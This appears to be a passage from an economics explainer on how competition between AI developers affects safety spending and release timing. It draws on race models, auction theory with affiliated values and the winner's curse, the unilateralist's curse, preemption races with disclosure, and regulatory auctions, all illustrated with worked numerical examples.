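Polborn's model produces the strongest downward pull on safety. A developer with stricter limits than its loosest rival can relax them and improve its chance of winning without adding risk, because that rival already determines the risk. It therefore relaxes its limits until they match the rival's. Even a developer that cares little about winning does this, so only the most reckless developer's preferences determine which common limits can last. Maximum recklessness is always one possible outcome, but if the developers choose in turn, they can settle on the safest of the possible outcomes.

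OpenAI's marginal-risk exception follows similar reasoning for misuse, although Polborn's developers gain a competitive advantage from looser limits even if nobody misuses the product.

When any system could cause a disaster on its own, overall safety is better described as the product of the developers' safety levels. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take this as their main case. As in the earlier example of two systems that could each ruin both developers, the systems' chances of avoiding disaster are multiplied together, so A's extra safety is worth more to A when B is safer.

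Suppose A and B each value survival at 100 points, and a developer gives up 60*a*² points to have a chance *a* of avoiding a disaster. A's best response is then five sixths of B's level. If B is at 90 percent, A chooses 75 percent, and if B drops to 60 percent, A drops to 50. If B responds in the same way, both levels fall step by step towards zero, even though complete safety by both would give each developer 40 points. Neither developer gains anything by being first, so the fall comes only from the danger that a disaster at either one poses to both.

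The direction depends on the cost of safety. If the 60 becomes 40, A's best response is one and a quarter times B's level, up to 100 percent. Each developer then raises its safety in response to the other, and from any starting point above zero both reach complete safety. Complementarity therefore means that developers move together, whether up or down.

Jensen and colleagues add a contest to the product, in which developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. They solve the model numerically for different compute prices. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the chance of disaster as small as desired. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend on safety without fear of losing, like a leader far ahead in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Smaller subsidies can do harm. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves, helping a weaker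 developer catch up encourages both developers to cut corners on safety. Subsidizing a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals can also lower overall safety.

When developers' safety efforts add up, a rival's lower safety investment can instead raise a developer's own. Suppose A and B both work on a method for detecting deception that either can use, and A thinks ten units of research are enough because more would add little. If B does six units, A does four. If B cuts its work to three, A does seven, and the total stays the same. The two efforts are strategic substitutes, and each developer has a reason to leave the work to the other.

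This result requires that the developers' safety work adds up to a shared total and that each extra unit is worth less as the total grows. If every unit were worth the same to A, A would do the same amount of safety work whatever B did.

Frontier developers face several of these situations at once, so a rival's cuts can have opposite effects on different parts of a developer's safety budget. If a rival closes its research group on deception and also shortens its tests, a developer may take over some of the lost research while shortening its own tests. The developer's total safety spending might barely change, but it would release its systems after less testing.

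In the release game of Choi and colleagues, a rival's early release makes a firm more inclined to release early too if the firm learns more from its own testing before release than it would from watching the rival's product. If it learns less from testing, it may prefer to wait.

Choi and colleagues find that the outcome also depends on the level of danger. For a given first-mover advantage, both firms may release earlier than would maximise their joint profit when the danger is low. At higher levels, too few release early, because each hopes to learn from the other's release. When the danger is high enough, neither releases early, and competition no longer distorts the choice. Flaws common to both systems make premature release more likely. A head start is worth most if both systems turn out to be safe, because only then does a firm have a competitor to stay ahead of.

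### Two supply chains

Competition pushes the travel agencies in Tsoy's model to spend more on safety. But in the version Tsoy solves, each agency's safety investment does not depend on what the others invest, so a rival's cut would not change it. This result relies on an approximation in which access to the AI model gives no agency enough of an advantage to drive the others out. Without that approximation, a careful agency might take so many customers that its rivals could no longer afford to invest.

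The agencies do respond to their supplier. Each has a target level of safety training and makes up whatever the supplier has left undone. If the target is equivalent to 100 units of the agency's own data, the agency adds 70 units when the supplier's training is worth 30, and 40 when it is worth 60. The efforts are substitutes, but extra work by the supplier never lowers total safety. Once the supplier's contribution passes 100, the agencies stop investing and the total rises with the supplier's work.

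Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a chain in which total safety can fall. One company builds a general AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can add more safety. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each finds additional safety increasingly expensive. In the simplest version of the model, without regulation, neither's effort depends on the other's, because each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue.

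A rule that applies only to the specialist changes this. In one of their examples, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and the regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.49. Although the product already exceeds this minimum, the general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it can leave more of the safety work to the specialist.

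Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, and the product earns one unit of revenue for each unit of safety. Without the rule, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety and earns a profit of about 0.19. With the rule, the general developer contributes nothing and earns about 0.25, while the specialist provides all the safety and earns almost nothing, though it still prefers this to leaving the market. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. This fall is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist lowers total safety in every version of this simple model in which both companies receive part of the revenue.

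If the regulator instead requires the general developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, each company contributes 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Neither would keep to this agreement voluntarily, because each would gain by doing less once it expected the other to comply. Regulating both makes the agreement binding, so companies in the chain might ask for regulation.

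Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect. When a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the agencies' finished chatbots, the supplier invests at least as much as before. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining in Laufer and colleagues' model. Part of the difference arises because the agencies in Tsoy's model already choose their own target, so a minimum below it requires no change from them and gives the supplier no opportunity to shift work onto them. A strict minimum can still do harm in Tsoy's model by making the AI system so expensive to use that the agencies abandon it.

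## How does auction theory value something whose worth depends on what others know?

In most of the race models above, developers learn nothing from one another about the danger, but real developers might, because their rivals run their own tests and act on the results. Economists have studied this kind of learning in auctions, where bidders often have to estimate the value of an object that others may understand better.

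The easy case is when each bidder knows what the object is worth to them. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at $100 should bid exactly $100, whatever the other bidders know. Bidding $90 could lose the object when they could have bought it for $95, and bidding $110 could mean paying $105 for it.

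An oil lease is hard to bid for because its worth depends on how much oil lies underground, and every company has a different estimate. Robert Wilson analysed such auctions in 1969 and 1977 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). His former student Paul Milgrom later studied objects whose value is partly common to all bidders and partly private to each.

### Signals, affiliation and the value function

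*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) models several bidders competing for a single object. Each bidder receives a signal, which is a single number. The object's worth to a bidder can depend on the bidder's own signal, on everyone else's signals and on facts that no bidder sees, such as an appraisal in the seller's files. A higher signal never lowers the object's worth. Purely private and purely common values are special cases.

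Milgrom and Weber also assume that signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. Suppose a safeguard has an even chance of working, and two developers each run a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Each developer gets a favourable result half the time, and both do 34 percent of the time. A developer with a favourable result should therefore put the chance that its rival has one too at 68 percent, up from 50 percent before it saw its own result.

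Formally, let *z* and *z*′ be any two possible sets of signals, and let *f* be the probability density. Let *z* ∨ *z*′ be the set made by taking the higher number in each position, and *z* ∧ *z*′ the set made by taking the lower. Signals are affiliated if *f*(*z* ∨ *z*′) × *f*(*z* ∧ *z*′) is at least *f*(*z*) × *f*(*z*′) for every *z* and *z*′. In the example, 0.34 × 0.34 is larger than 0.16 × 0.16, so the two test results are affiliated. Independent signals are also affiliated, because the two sides are equal.

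The value function, *v*(*x*, *y*), is what the object is worth on average to a bidder whose own signal is *x* when the highest signal among the other bidders is *y*. Milgrom and Weber prove that a second-price auction has an equilibrium in which every bidder bids *v*(*x*, *x*), the object's average worth to them if the highest signal among the other bidders were the same as their own.

Suppose all your rivals follow this rule and the strongest of them has signal *a*. If you win, you pay *v*(*a*, *a*) for an object worth *v*(*x*, *a*) to you. Since the value rises with your own signal, the object is worth more than its price exactly when *x* is greater than *a*. A bid of *v*(*x*, *x*) wins in those cases and no others, so no other bid can do better.

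### The wallet game

*Almost Common Value Auctions* (Klemperer, 1997) explains such auctions with a classroom game. Two players each know how much money is in their own wallet, and they bid for the combined contents of both wallets.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob bid for the combined contents of their two wallets, and the winner pays the other's bid. Each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount from $0 to $100, and each bidder knows only what is in their own. Alice has $30. She might reason that Bob has $50 on average and bid $80. But if Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30. He then has $15 on average, so the wallets together hold an average of $45, while she pays an average of $65 and loses $20. This is the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who was too optimistic.

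The value function is *v*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y*, so each bidder's equilibrium bid is twice the money in their own wallet, and Alice, who has $30, should bid $60. If Bob has $20, he bids $40, and Alice wins and pays $40 for $50. If he has $45, he bids $90 and wins, and Alice would have had to pay $90 for $75 to beat him. Levin and Kagel (2003) point out in *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited* that neither the winner nor the loser has any regrets once the wallets are open.

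The amounts in the wallets are independent, so Alice's $30 gives her no clue about Bob's wallet, but Bob's money still affects the value of what she is bidding for. Affiliation concerns whether your evidence helps you guess a rival's, while interdependent values concern whether the rival's evidence would change what the object is worth to you.

The equilibrium of bidding double is fragile. Levin and Kagel explain that if one of the two players values the wallets even slightly more than the other, that player always wins in the standard equilibrium, and the average price falls by a quarter when all amounts are equally likely. They find that adding a second ordinary bidder removes this dramatic effect. *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria* (Umbhauer, 2015) shows that there are also many other equilibria. In one of them, Alice bids $100 more than her wallet holds and Bob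 bids only what his holds, so Alice always wins and pays Bob's amount. Bob has no reason to outbid her, because he would pay $100 more than her wallet holds, and his own wallet holds at most $100. People do not necessarily play any of these equilibria. *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* (Avery and Kagel, 1997) reports experiments in which evenly matched bidders suffered from the winner's curse, and a small private advantage had only a proportionate effect on prices.

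Developers always differ in their customers, chips and budgets, so these results are a reason not to carry the exact bids over to safety. The value function carries over better because it describes what something is worth given the evidence and requires no assumption about how rivals behave.

### A safety measure worth *x* + 0.5*y*

Economists do not appear to have applied affiliated values to developers' safety spending. Tsoy, for example, relates safety investment to research on supply chains and information security. The example below is therefore only an illustration with convenient numbers.

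Developers A and B are considering the same safety measure. Each has tested how much harm it would prevent and received a signal between 0 and 100, *x* for A and *y* for B. The measure is worth *x* + 0.5*y* points to A. A's signal counts fully because A tested its own systems, and B's counts for half because B's systems are similar but not identical to A's. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of formula, in which the value to a bidder is its own signal plus a fraction of the other bidders' signals.

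Suppose A's signal is 80. If A knows nothing about B's tests and every value of B's signal, *y*, is equally likely, A should expect *y* to be 50, and the measure is worth 105. If A learns that *y* is 90, the measure is worth 125, and if *y* is 10, it is worth 85. A's willingness to invest can therefore vary by 40 points without any change in its own evidence, its rival's speed or the harm its rival's systems might do.

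If the measure costs A 110 points, A would not buy it without seeing B's signal. If A could see the signal, it would buy whenever *y* was above 60. That happens 40 percent of the time, and A then gains 10 points on average. Before A sees the signal, access to it is therefore worth 4 points (40 percent of 10).

Affiliation makes news from B less surprising. If A's high signal leads it to expect a *y* of 65 rather than 50, the measure is worth 112.5 to A. Learning that *y* is 90 then adds 12.5 points instead of 20, while learning that it is 10 subtracts 27.5 instead of 20. Developers with similar tests therefore learn less from each other when their results agree and more when they disagree.

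In a second-price auction for the measure, A would bid *v*(80, 80), which is 120. That bidding rule doesn't carry over to safety, because A isn't bidding against B. It pays engineers and chip suppliers, whose prices don't depend on B's signal. The value function still applies, so A should buy the measure whenever it costs less than 80 plus half of its best estimate of *y*.

The weight of 0.5 also means that each developer's evidence matters more to that developer than to its rival. The usual form of this assumption is the single-crossing condition, under which a bidder's signal changes its own value at least as much as anyone else's (Eden, Goldner and Zheng, 2021, *Private Interdependent Valuations*). Safety evidence could break this condition. For example, if B finds a flaw in a training method that A relies on more heavily, the finding matters more to A. Eden and colleagues also argue that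 others normally don't know how a bidder weighs their evidence. B may not know whether A gives B's tests a weight of 0.5 or 0.1, so B cannot predict how strongly A will react to them.

### When a rival's spending reveals its signal

A will rarely see B's test results, but it may see what B spends. In some auctions, a bidder's behaviour reveals their signal exactly. Milgrom and Weber analyse an ascending auction in which the price climbs and bidders drop out in public. Suppose three people bid for the combined contents of their wallets. In equilibrium, as long as nobody has left, each bidder stays until the price reaches three times the money in their own wallet. If someone leaves at $60, the others know that person's wallet holds $20. A bidder with $50, who had planned to stay until $150, now leaves at $120 (twice $50, plus $20). The inference works because only the money in the wallet affects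 when a bidder leaves.

Suppose AI developers A and B each have a private signal about the value of a safety measure, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the measure is worth a developer's own signal plus half its rival's. The measure costs B 75 points and costs A, whose systems are larger, 110. B knows nothing about A's signal and expects it to be 50, so B buys the measure only if its own signal is above 50. A's signal is 80. If B buys, A can conclude that B's signal is between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, which makes the measure worth 117.5 to A. If B does not buy, the average is 25 and the measure is worth 92.5 to A. A therefore buys the measure only if B does. A developer's safety spending also has many other causes.

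Now take two cases. In the first, there is an even chance that B wants the publicity and will buy the measure whatever its tests found. In the second, there is an even chance that B is racing and will skip the measure whatever its tests found. The table gives what the measure is worth to A in each case, and A buys only if that value is above 110.

| | After B buys | After B does not buy |
|---|---|---|
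| **B acts on its tests** | 117.5 | 92.5 |
| **B may be buying for publicity** | 109 | 92.5 |
| **B may be racing** | 117.5 | 101 |

If B may be buying for publicity, its purchase no longer persuades A that the measure is worthwhile, but a decision not to buy is as strong a sign against the measure as before. If B may be racing, A can't tell much from its failure to invest, because haste would explain it as well as a poor test result. A purchase is still good evidence, since a developer in a hurry would pay for the measure only if it thought it worthwhile. Strong competition thus makes low safety spending a weaker signal of low danger, and A would be wrong to relax much just because its rivals spend little.

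B's purchase also reveals less to A if B already knows A's signal, because the purchase then partly reflects A's own evidence. If B knows that *x* is 80, the measure is worth *y* + 40 to B, so B buys it whenever *y* is above 35. A learns only that *y* is between 35 and 100, and the measure is worth about 114 to A instead of 117.5.

Even a rival that acts only on its evidence may have evidence about something that matters only to itself. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) distinguishes such signals from evidence about a shared fact. Suppose developers A and B would both benefit from a safeguard if regulators became stricter, which neither can predict, and each privately knows how much its own customers want the safeguard. B's purchase then reveals something about B's customers but nothing about regulators, so A should ignore it, even though the safeguard's value to both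 developers depends on what regulators do.

Knowing the exact size of a rival's safety budget isn't enough to know what the rival has learned about the danger. Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that monitoring how much compute goes to safety doesn't make any findings public. A laboratory that spends 15 percent of its compute on safety may have found a serious danger, or it may have promised investors that it would spend that much.

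### Where safety differs from an auction

Milgrom and Weber's model suits AI developers in some ways. Each developer's evidence bears on what a safeguard is worth to the others, and different developers' evidence probably agrees more often than it would by chance because they train their systems in similar ways.

Milgrom and Weber's bidders compete for a single object, whereas developer A's purchase of a safety measure doesn't stop developer B from buying it too. A doesn't have to outbid B, so A can't infer from its purchase that B's signal was lower. A learns about B only from what B does or discloses.

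A losing bidder in their model also pays nothing and gets nothing. But a developer that goes without a safety measure still faces danger, including from its rivals' systems. B's purchase can therefore change the measure's worth to A directly, as well as through what it reveals. In the example, what B's purchase reveals raises the measure's worth to A from 105 to 117.5. Suppose the purchase also removes part of a danger that A's own measure would have reduced, which lowers the measure's worth to A by 15, to 102.5. A then wants the measure less than it did before B bought it, although it now thinks the measure works better. If the measure protects A more when B has it too, as with two systems that could each ruin both developers, both changes raise its worth to A.

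A single number is also a poor summary of safety evidence. Milgrom and Weber acknowledge that their signal has to capture everything a bidder knows about the object's value and about the other bidders' signals. A developer may find that its systems are more dangerous than it thought, which makes a safeguard worth more, and also that the safeguard is easy to defeat, which makes it worth less. A rival that learns only that the developer values the safeguard at 60 cannot tell whether to look for a better safeguard or stop worrying.

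### An all-pay auction for safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) applies an auction to AI safety, but it uses private values. The auction is meant to get developers to exceed a legal minimum. It is an all-pay auction, so every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins, just as a developer cannot recover what it spent making a model safer.

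A regulator sets a minimum level of compliance, which might cover safety, bias or privacy. Each developer decides how much to spend on its model and submits the model to the regulator, which bars any that fall below the minimum. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Models that lose their pairing may still be released.

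With a minimum and no premium, developers spend just enough to meet the minimum or stay out of the market. With the premium, each developer that takes part also spends an extra amount equal to its chance of beating a random opponent, multiplied by the average value of the premium to the opponents it would beat. Suppose meeting the minimum costs $50 million, and the premium is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $20 million to a developer. A developer that values it at $10 million beats half of its possible opponents, who value it at $5 million on average, so it spends $2.5 million on top of the $50 million. A developer that values it at $20 million spends an extra $10 million.

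The premium also draws in developers that would otherwise stay out. If releasing a model is worth $49 million to the developer that values the premium at $10 million, that developer would lose $1 million by meeting only the minimum. With the premium on offer, it spends $52.5 million and expects to get back $54 million.

Bornstein and colleagues report that, compared with a bare minimum, the auction raises spending on compliance by as much as 20 percent and participation by as much as 15 percent. They calculated these figures from their equations, using two assumed distributions of how much developers value release and the premium, so the figures do not describe how real companies behave. The percentages are also approximate, because the formulas count as opponents some developers that would stay out. For example, if the minimum costs 0.5 on the paper's scale, a developer with a total value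 of 0.6, 30 percent of it from the premium, would lose by taking part, yet the calculation includes it.

The paper's one experiment with trained models tests whether more compliance costs more. The researchers trained image classifiers to recognise gender and raised the share of training images showing a minority racial group from 5 to 50 percent. The paper's measure of the gap in error rates between groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption that a developer can increase compliance by collecting more data, at least for fairness in a small classifier. Bornstein and colleagues leave open how a regulator would verify the compliance of submitted models, but suggest that it might get access to the models or their internal parameters.

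The auction reverses the usual race, because the developer that gets ahead on compliance wins the prize. But each developer knows what release and the premium are worth to it, and nothing a rival discovers can change those amounts. If A learns that a safeguard it planned to use failed in B's tests, the safeguard becomes worth less to A in the example with *x* + 0.5*y*, but in the auction A still buys it if it improves the model's score. For the same reason, developers that privately knew the regulator's test missed a serious danger would keep spending money to do well on it.

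## Is the first developer to deploy the one that has most underestimated the danger?

Being first to release a new kind of AI system, unlike winning the regulator's auction, gives a developer evidence about how dangerous its model is, because rivals could have released similar systems and have not. They may be slower, or their tests may have gone worse. If bad test results are often the reason, the first developer to deploy will tend to be one that has underestimated the danger.

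Alice lost money in the wallet game for the same reason. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) traces the idea to three petroleum engineers, who argued in 1971 that oil companies earned poor returns on offshore leases because each company bid on its own estimate. Suppose five companies estimate the value of a lease worth $100 million, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of the five estimates averages about $123 million, so the winner has usually overestimated.

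### One optimist among five developers

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) applies this reasoning to decisions that any one member of a group can make for everyone. Even when all the members want only the common good and their estimates are right on average, the group acts too often, because its most optimistic member decides.

Suppose the true value of releasing a system is −10 points, counting its benefits and dangers to everyone. Each developer's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. A developer expects a gain if its error is above +10, which happens 31 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that all of them expect a loss is 0.69⁵, or 16 percent, so the chance that at least one expects a gain is 84 percent. The five estimates average −10, but the highest averages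 about +13.

These figures assume independent errors, but developers with similar methods probably make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance of each error came from a flaw common to all five tests, the chance that at least one developer sees a gain would be about 65 percent. If the errors were identical, it would be 31 percent, the same as for a single developer.

The curse can also block a worthwhile action when every developer has to take part. Suppose a joint pause is truly worth +10 points and fails if any of five developers refuses to join. There is then an 84 percent chance that at least one of them wrongly expects a loss and refuses.

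The first developer to deploy need not be the one that has most underestimated the danger. It may have finished earlier, stand to earn more, or care less about harm to others. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (Chen, Nguyen and Shum, 2026) shows that winning is good news when bidders disagree about which circumstances make the object valuable. Suppose developer A's heavily guarded system will sell well if regulators turn strict, and developer B's will sell well if they don't. If B holds back, it may have learned that regulators are turning strict, which is good for A. B's restraint doesn't reassure A in this way when the hidden fact is a danger that threatens both developers alike.

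### The margin that rivals call for

A developer can correct for the curse without seeing its rivals' tests. If B releases anyway, A's decision changes little, so A should judge the value of releasing on the assumption that B has decided against it. Suppose both developers know that releases of this kind are as likely to be good as bad, with true values that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. A should then release only if its own estimate is above about 11. When A's estimate is at that cutoff and B holds back, B's estimate is about −11 on average, so the two cancel out.

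Bostrom and colleagues calculate how the cutoff rises with the number of agents. On this scale, it is 0 for a lone developer, 11 for two and 20 for four. The same formula gives about 23 for five.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* concludes from this reasoning that the curse affects only agents who act naively on their own evidence. Bostrom and colleagues had already made this point, but doubted that people could do the calculation in practice. They also discuss sharing evidence and letting one member of the group decide. The table compares these remedies for five developers whose errors are independent.

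| How the five developers decide | Chance of release if it is worth −10 | Chance of release if it is worth +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 84% | almost 100% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 23 | 23% | 78% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 31% | 69% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 13% | 87% |

Sharing the evidence does best because it reduces the errors themselves. The higher cutoff prevents most bad releases but also blocks some good ones.

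The cutoff of 23 is calculated for the case where all five developers use it. If one developer adopts it while the other four act on any estimate above zero, the chance of a bad release falls only from 84 to 78 percent. The careful developer also gives up some chances to be first. A race therefore discourages developers from using the margin and lets the least cautious developer undo most of its benefit.

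### A race between firms that understand the curse

Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that make the correction and race anyway. Several firms consider the same risky project, which is either sound or unsound for all of them. Investing is irreversible, and only the first firm to invest can earn anything. Each firm runs its own tests while it waits. Only an unsound project can fail these tests, and it eventually does. Each failure becomes public with some probability and otherwise remains the firm's secret. A firm that learns of a failure drops out quietly.

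Suppose two firms each think there is a 50 percent chance that a project is sound. Investing costs $70 million and brings the first firm to invest $100 million if the project is sound, so a firm breaks even when it is 70 percent confident that it is. If the project is unsound, each firm's tests turn up an average of 0.8 failures a year, so each firm has a 55 percent chance of seeing at least one in the first year.

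If every failure becomes public and none has been reported, both firms know that all their tests have been clean. Their confidence reaches 70 percent after about six months, and both then try to invest. If failures stay secret, each firm can rely only on its own tests, and neither invests for about 13 months. Secrecy delays investment because a rival that has not invested may have found a failure and left.

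The firms cannot settle on a shared date when failures may stay secret. Suppose both planned to invest at 13 months, with a coin toss to decide who goes first if both are still in the race. If one has dropped out, which happens only when the project is unsound, the other wins without a toss. A firm that wins at the shared date can therefore be only 60 percent confident that the project is sound, while a firm that invests a day earlier is 70 percent confident and sure to be first. Each firm wants to invest slightly before the other, so in equilibrium both choose their dates at random from 13 months onwards. As time passes, a firm's clean tests raise its confidence as much as its rival's inaction lowers it, so confidence stays at 70 percent.

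The firm that invests first in this equilibrium has not underestimated the danger. It is 70 percent confident that its project is sound, and it is right 70 percent of the time. But competition has eliminated its safety margin, and it expects to make no profit. A sound project always goes ahead, and in this example an unsound one goes ahead 43 percent of the time, whether failures are public or secret and however many firms compete. More openness lets the firms learn faster, but they respond by investing sooner. Firms that could agree on an investment date would wait longer and would gain from both openness and additional testers.

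### What disclosure changes

The choice between openness and secrecy still matters if society weighs success and failure differently from the firms. Society prefers secrecy if its loss from an unsound project, relative to its gain from a sound one, is larger than the firms'. In the model, secrecy postpones investment but doesn't prevent any unsound investments, so delay is its only benefit. For AI, that delay would be worth more if safety researchers used it well.

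Suppose one of the two firms publishes every failure and the other publishes none. The secretive firm sees both firms' failures, while the open firm sees only its own. Because the open firm knows it is at a disadvantage, it stays out of the race 57 percent of the time. The secretive firm then expects a profit of about $8.6 million, and the open firm expects none. Total expected profit is zero when both firms disclose equally, and Bobtcheff and colleagues find that it is highest when the firms' disclosure is as unequal as possible.

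A regulator usually has to apply one disclosure rule to everyone. Bobtcheff and colleagues analyze a rule that raises both firms' disclosure by the same amount, and find that its effect on total profit depends on how much a firm earns by coming second. The rule lowers total profit if second place pays almost nothing and raises it if second place pays nearly as much as first. For amounts in between, more disclosure raises total profit up to a point and then lowers it. They conclude that regulators should soften winner-take-all competition before they promote openness. They add that the more secretive firm may sometimes gain from a stricter rule and lobby for it.

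A regulator could instead pay firms to disclose failures. In this version, firms commit to a disclosure policy before the race and cannot invent failures to scare off rivals. With no payment, neither firm discloses anything, and with a large enough payment both disclose everything. In between, a firm has less reason to disclose the more its rival does, because hiding failures is most profitable against an open rival. The best payment makes each firm equally likely to publish everything or nothing, which maximises the chance that only one of them discloses. In the example, it is about $8.6 million per disclosed failure. In the main case that Bobtcheff and colleagues analyse, the best payment is largest when second place is worth a moderate amount.

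These results are based on a measure of welfare that counts only the firms' profits, which leaves out most of what makes AI dangerous. But some empirical evidence suggests that firms do learn from a rival's withdrawal. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger of drug companies, which have to report their trial results. When a rival gave up a project, companies using similar technology were more likely to give up theirs, even though they had one fewer competitor.

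### Releasing early or testing first

Several companies can sell AI systems at the same time, and an unsafe system largely harms other people. Choi and colleagues include both facts in their two-firm release game. They describe the investment race as an extreme case of their model, in which the two systems share every flaw and the winner takes the whole market.

Suppose a firm with the market to itself earns 100 points in each period from a safe system. If the system is unsafe, the firm loses 100 points in liability and then withdraws it. Two firms selling at the same time normally split these gains and losses, but a firm whose early release proved safe keeps 80 percent of the market when its rival follows. Each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and a test finds every flaw. The table gives developer A's expected points over the two periods.

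| | Unrelated flaws | Identical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait and test** | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| **A waits, B releases** | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| **A releases, B waits** | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| **Both release** | 29.9 | 17.5 |

When the flaws are unrelated, A's best response is to copy B. If B waits, A does better by waiting (34.9 against 31.0), and if B releases, A does better by releasing (29.9 against 28.8). Both would prefer that everyone test, but each may release for fear that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

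When the flaws are identical, A does better by releasing no matter what B does, and both end up with 17.5 points instead of 22.5. With everything else unchanged, including the quality of the tests, identical flaws raise the chance that both systems are safe from 20 to 45 percent, and that is when a head start helps. Shared training methods can therefore encourage developers to rush even if they don't make any single system more dangerous.

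B's release makes A's own release more attractive partly because the early losses are split. It also does so when A's test is so informative that A would release after a clean result even if B's system had just failed. Choi and colleagues prove that, in that case, if A would release early when B waits, it would also release early when B releases. The reverse does not hold, so a race could start purely because each firm expects the other to release early.

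Weak tests can produce the opposite problem. Suppose both systems have the same flaws, each has a 65 percent chance of being unsafe, a test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 75 percent of the market. If B releases, A earns 8.75 points by waiting to see what happens and 2.5 by releasing too. If B waits, A earns 0.9 by waiting and loses 3.75 by releasing alone. Both therefore wait and earn 0.9 each, although they would earn 2.5 each if both released.

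Choi and colleagues map these outcomes for the case where liability equals the profit from a safe system and the two periods count equally. If an early firm keeps 75 percent of the market, the outcomes are as follows.

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Possible departure from the firms' best joint choice |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | Both release too early |
| 60 to 73% | Too few release early |
| Above 73% | None, because neither releases early |

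Below 50 percent, an early release is profitable from the start, and both firms release. Within each of the first two rows, the problem arises only for some combinations of test quality and shared flaws, and better tests can make it more or less likely. A larger head start extends the range of premature release, which reaches 64 percent if an early firm keeps 90 percent of the market. The map assumes that firms avoid the fear-driven race whenever they could both do better by waiting. Without that assumption, premature release also occurs in the second row and in systems with unrelated flaws.

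"Too few" refers only to profit. When an unsafe system does great harm to others and the two periods count about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, firms that wait for each other's mistakes serve society's interest, though for selfish reasons.

The winner's curse also appears in this model once both firms have tested. If their systems share every flaw and the tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, a firm without a rival would release after a clean test as long as the chance of danger before testing was below 77 percent. With a rival, releasing after a clean test is profitable for both firms only below 66 percent. The threshold is lower because the firms share the profits if the systems are safe, but if they are unsafe, one firm may bear the whole loss alone because its rival's test caught the flaw and the rival stayed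 out of the market.

Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable for a share of the harm equal to their share of the benefits. If customers gain three points for every point a firm earns, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. This would align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm could still release early to get ahead of the other. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm. If a system could not be withdrawn, its developer would have one less reason to release early, because it could not learn from the release and stop in time. Firms in the model also cannot spend money on making their systems safer, so they can invest in safety only by delaying release.

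### Do bidders correct for the curse?

People in laboratory auctions often don't make this correction. In the first such experiment, by Bazerman and Samuelson in 1983, business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. Their estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Kagel and Levin describe later experiments in which bidders played repeatedly for cash and saw the result after each round. Each bidder received a signal that could be wrong by up to a known maximum in either direction. To break even on average, the bidder with the highest signal must bid below it by (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the maximum error, where *n* is the number of bidders. That is 60 percent of the maximum error with four bidders and 75 percent with seven. In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 when they won, although ideal bidding would have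 earned them $1.90. Two in five went bankrupt. Professionals from the construction industry made similar mistakes.

Experience helped bidders only in small groups. Those who had taken part before earned an average of $4.32 per auction against two or three rivals but lost an average of $0.54 against five or six. They should have bid more cautiously as the number of rivals rose, but they bid more aggressively. If developers behave the same way, they will reduce their safety margins as the number of rivals grows, when they should increase them.

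Public evidence reduced the damage from the winner's curse. When the experimenters announced the lowest signal in the larger groups, the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction because the most optimistic bidders lowered their bids. Bidders who had already corrected for the curse would have paid $1.78 more.

Some economists suspected that the bidders were overbidding because they could not lose more than their starting cash. But Kagel and Levin found that nearly all bidders had enough money at stake to make overbidding a bad idea, and other researchers got similar results after requiring bidders to work off any losses. This explanation may apply better to AI developers than to the laboratory bidders, since a company cannot pay for more harm than it is worth.

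Even experienced bidders correct only partly. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines Avery and Kagel's experiment, a version of the wallet game. For each extra point of signal, a naive bidder, like Alice when she bid $80, raises her bid by one point, and an equilibrium bidder raises it by two. Experienced bidders raised theirs by 1.34 points, about a third of the way from naive to equilibrium bidding. Naive bidding was more common among beginners.

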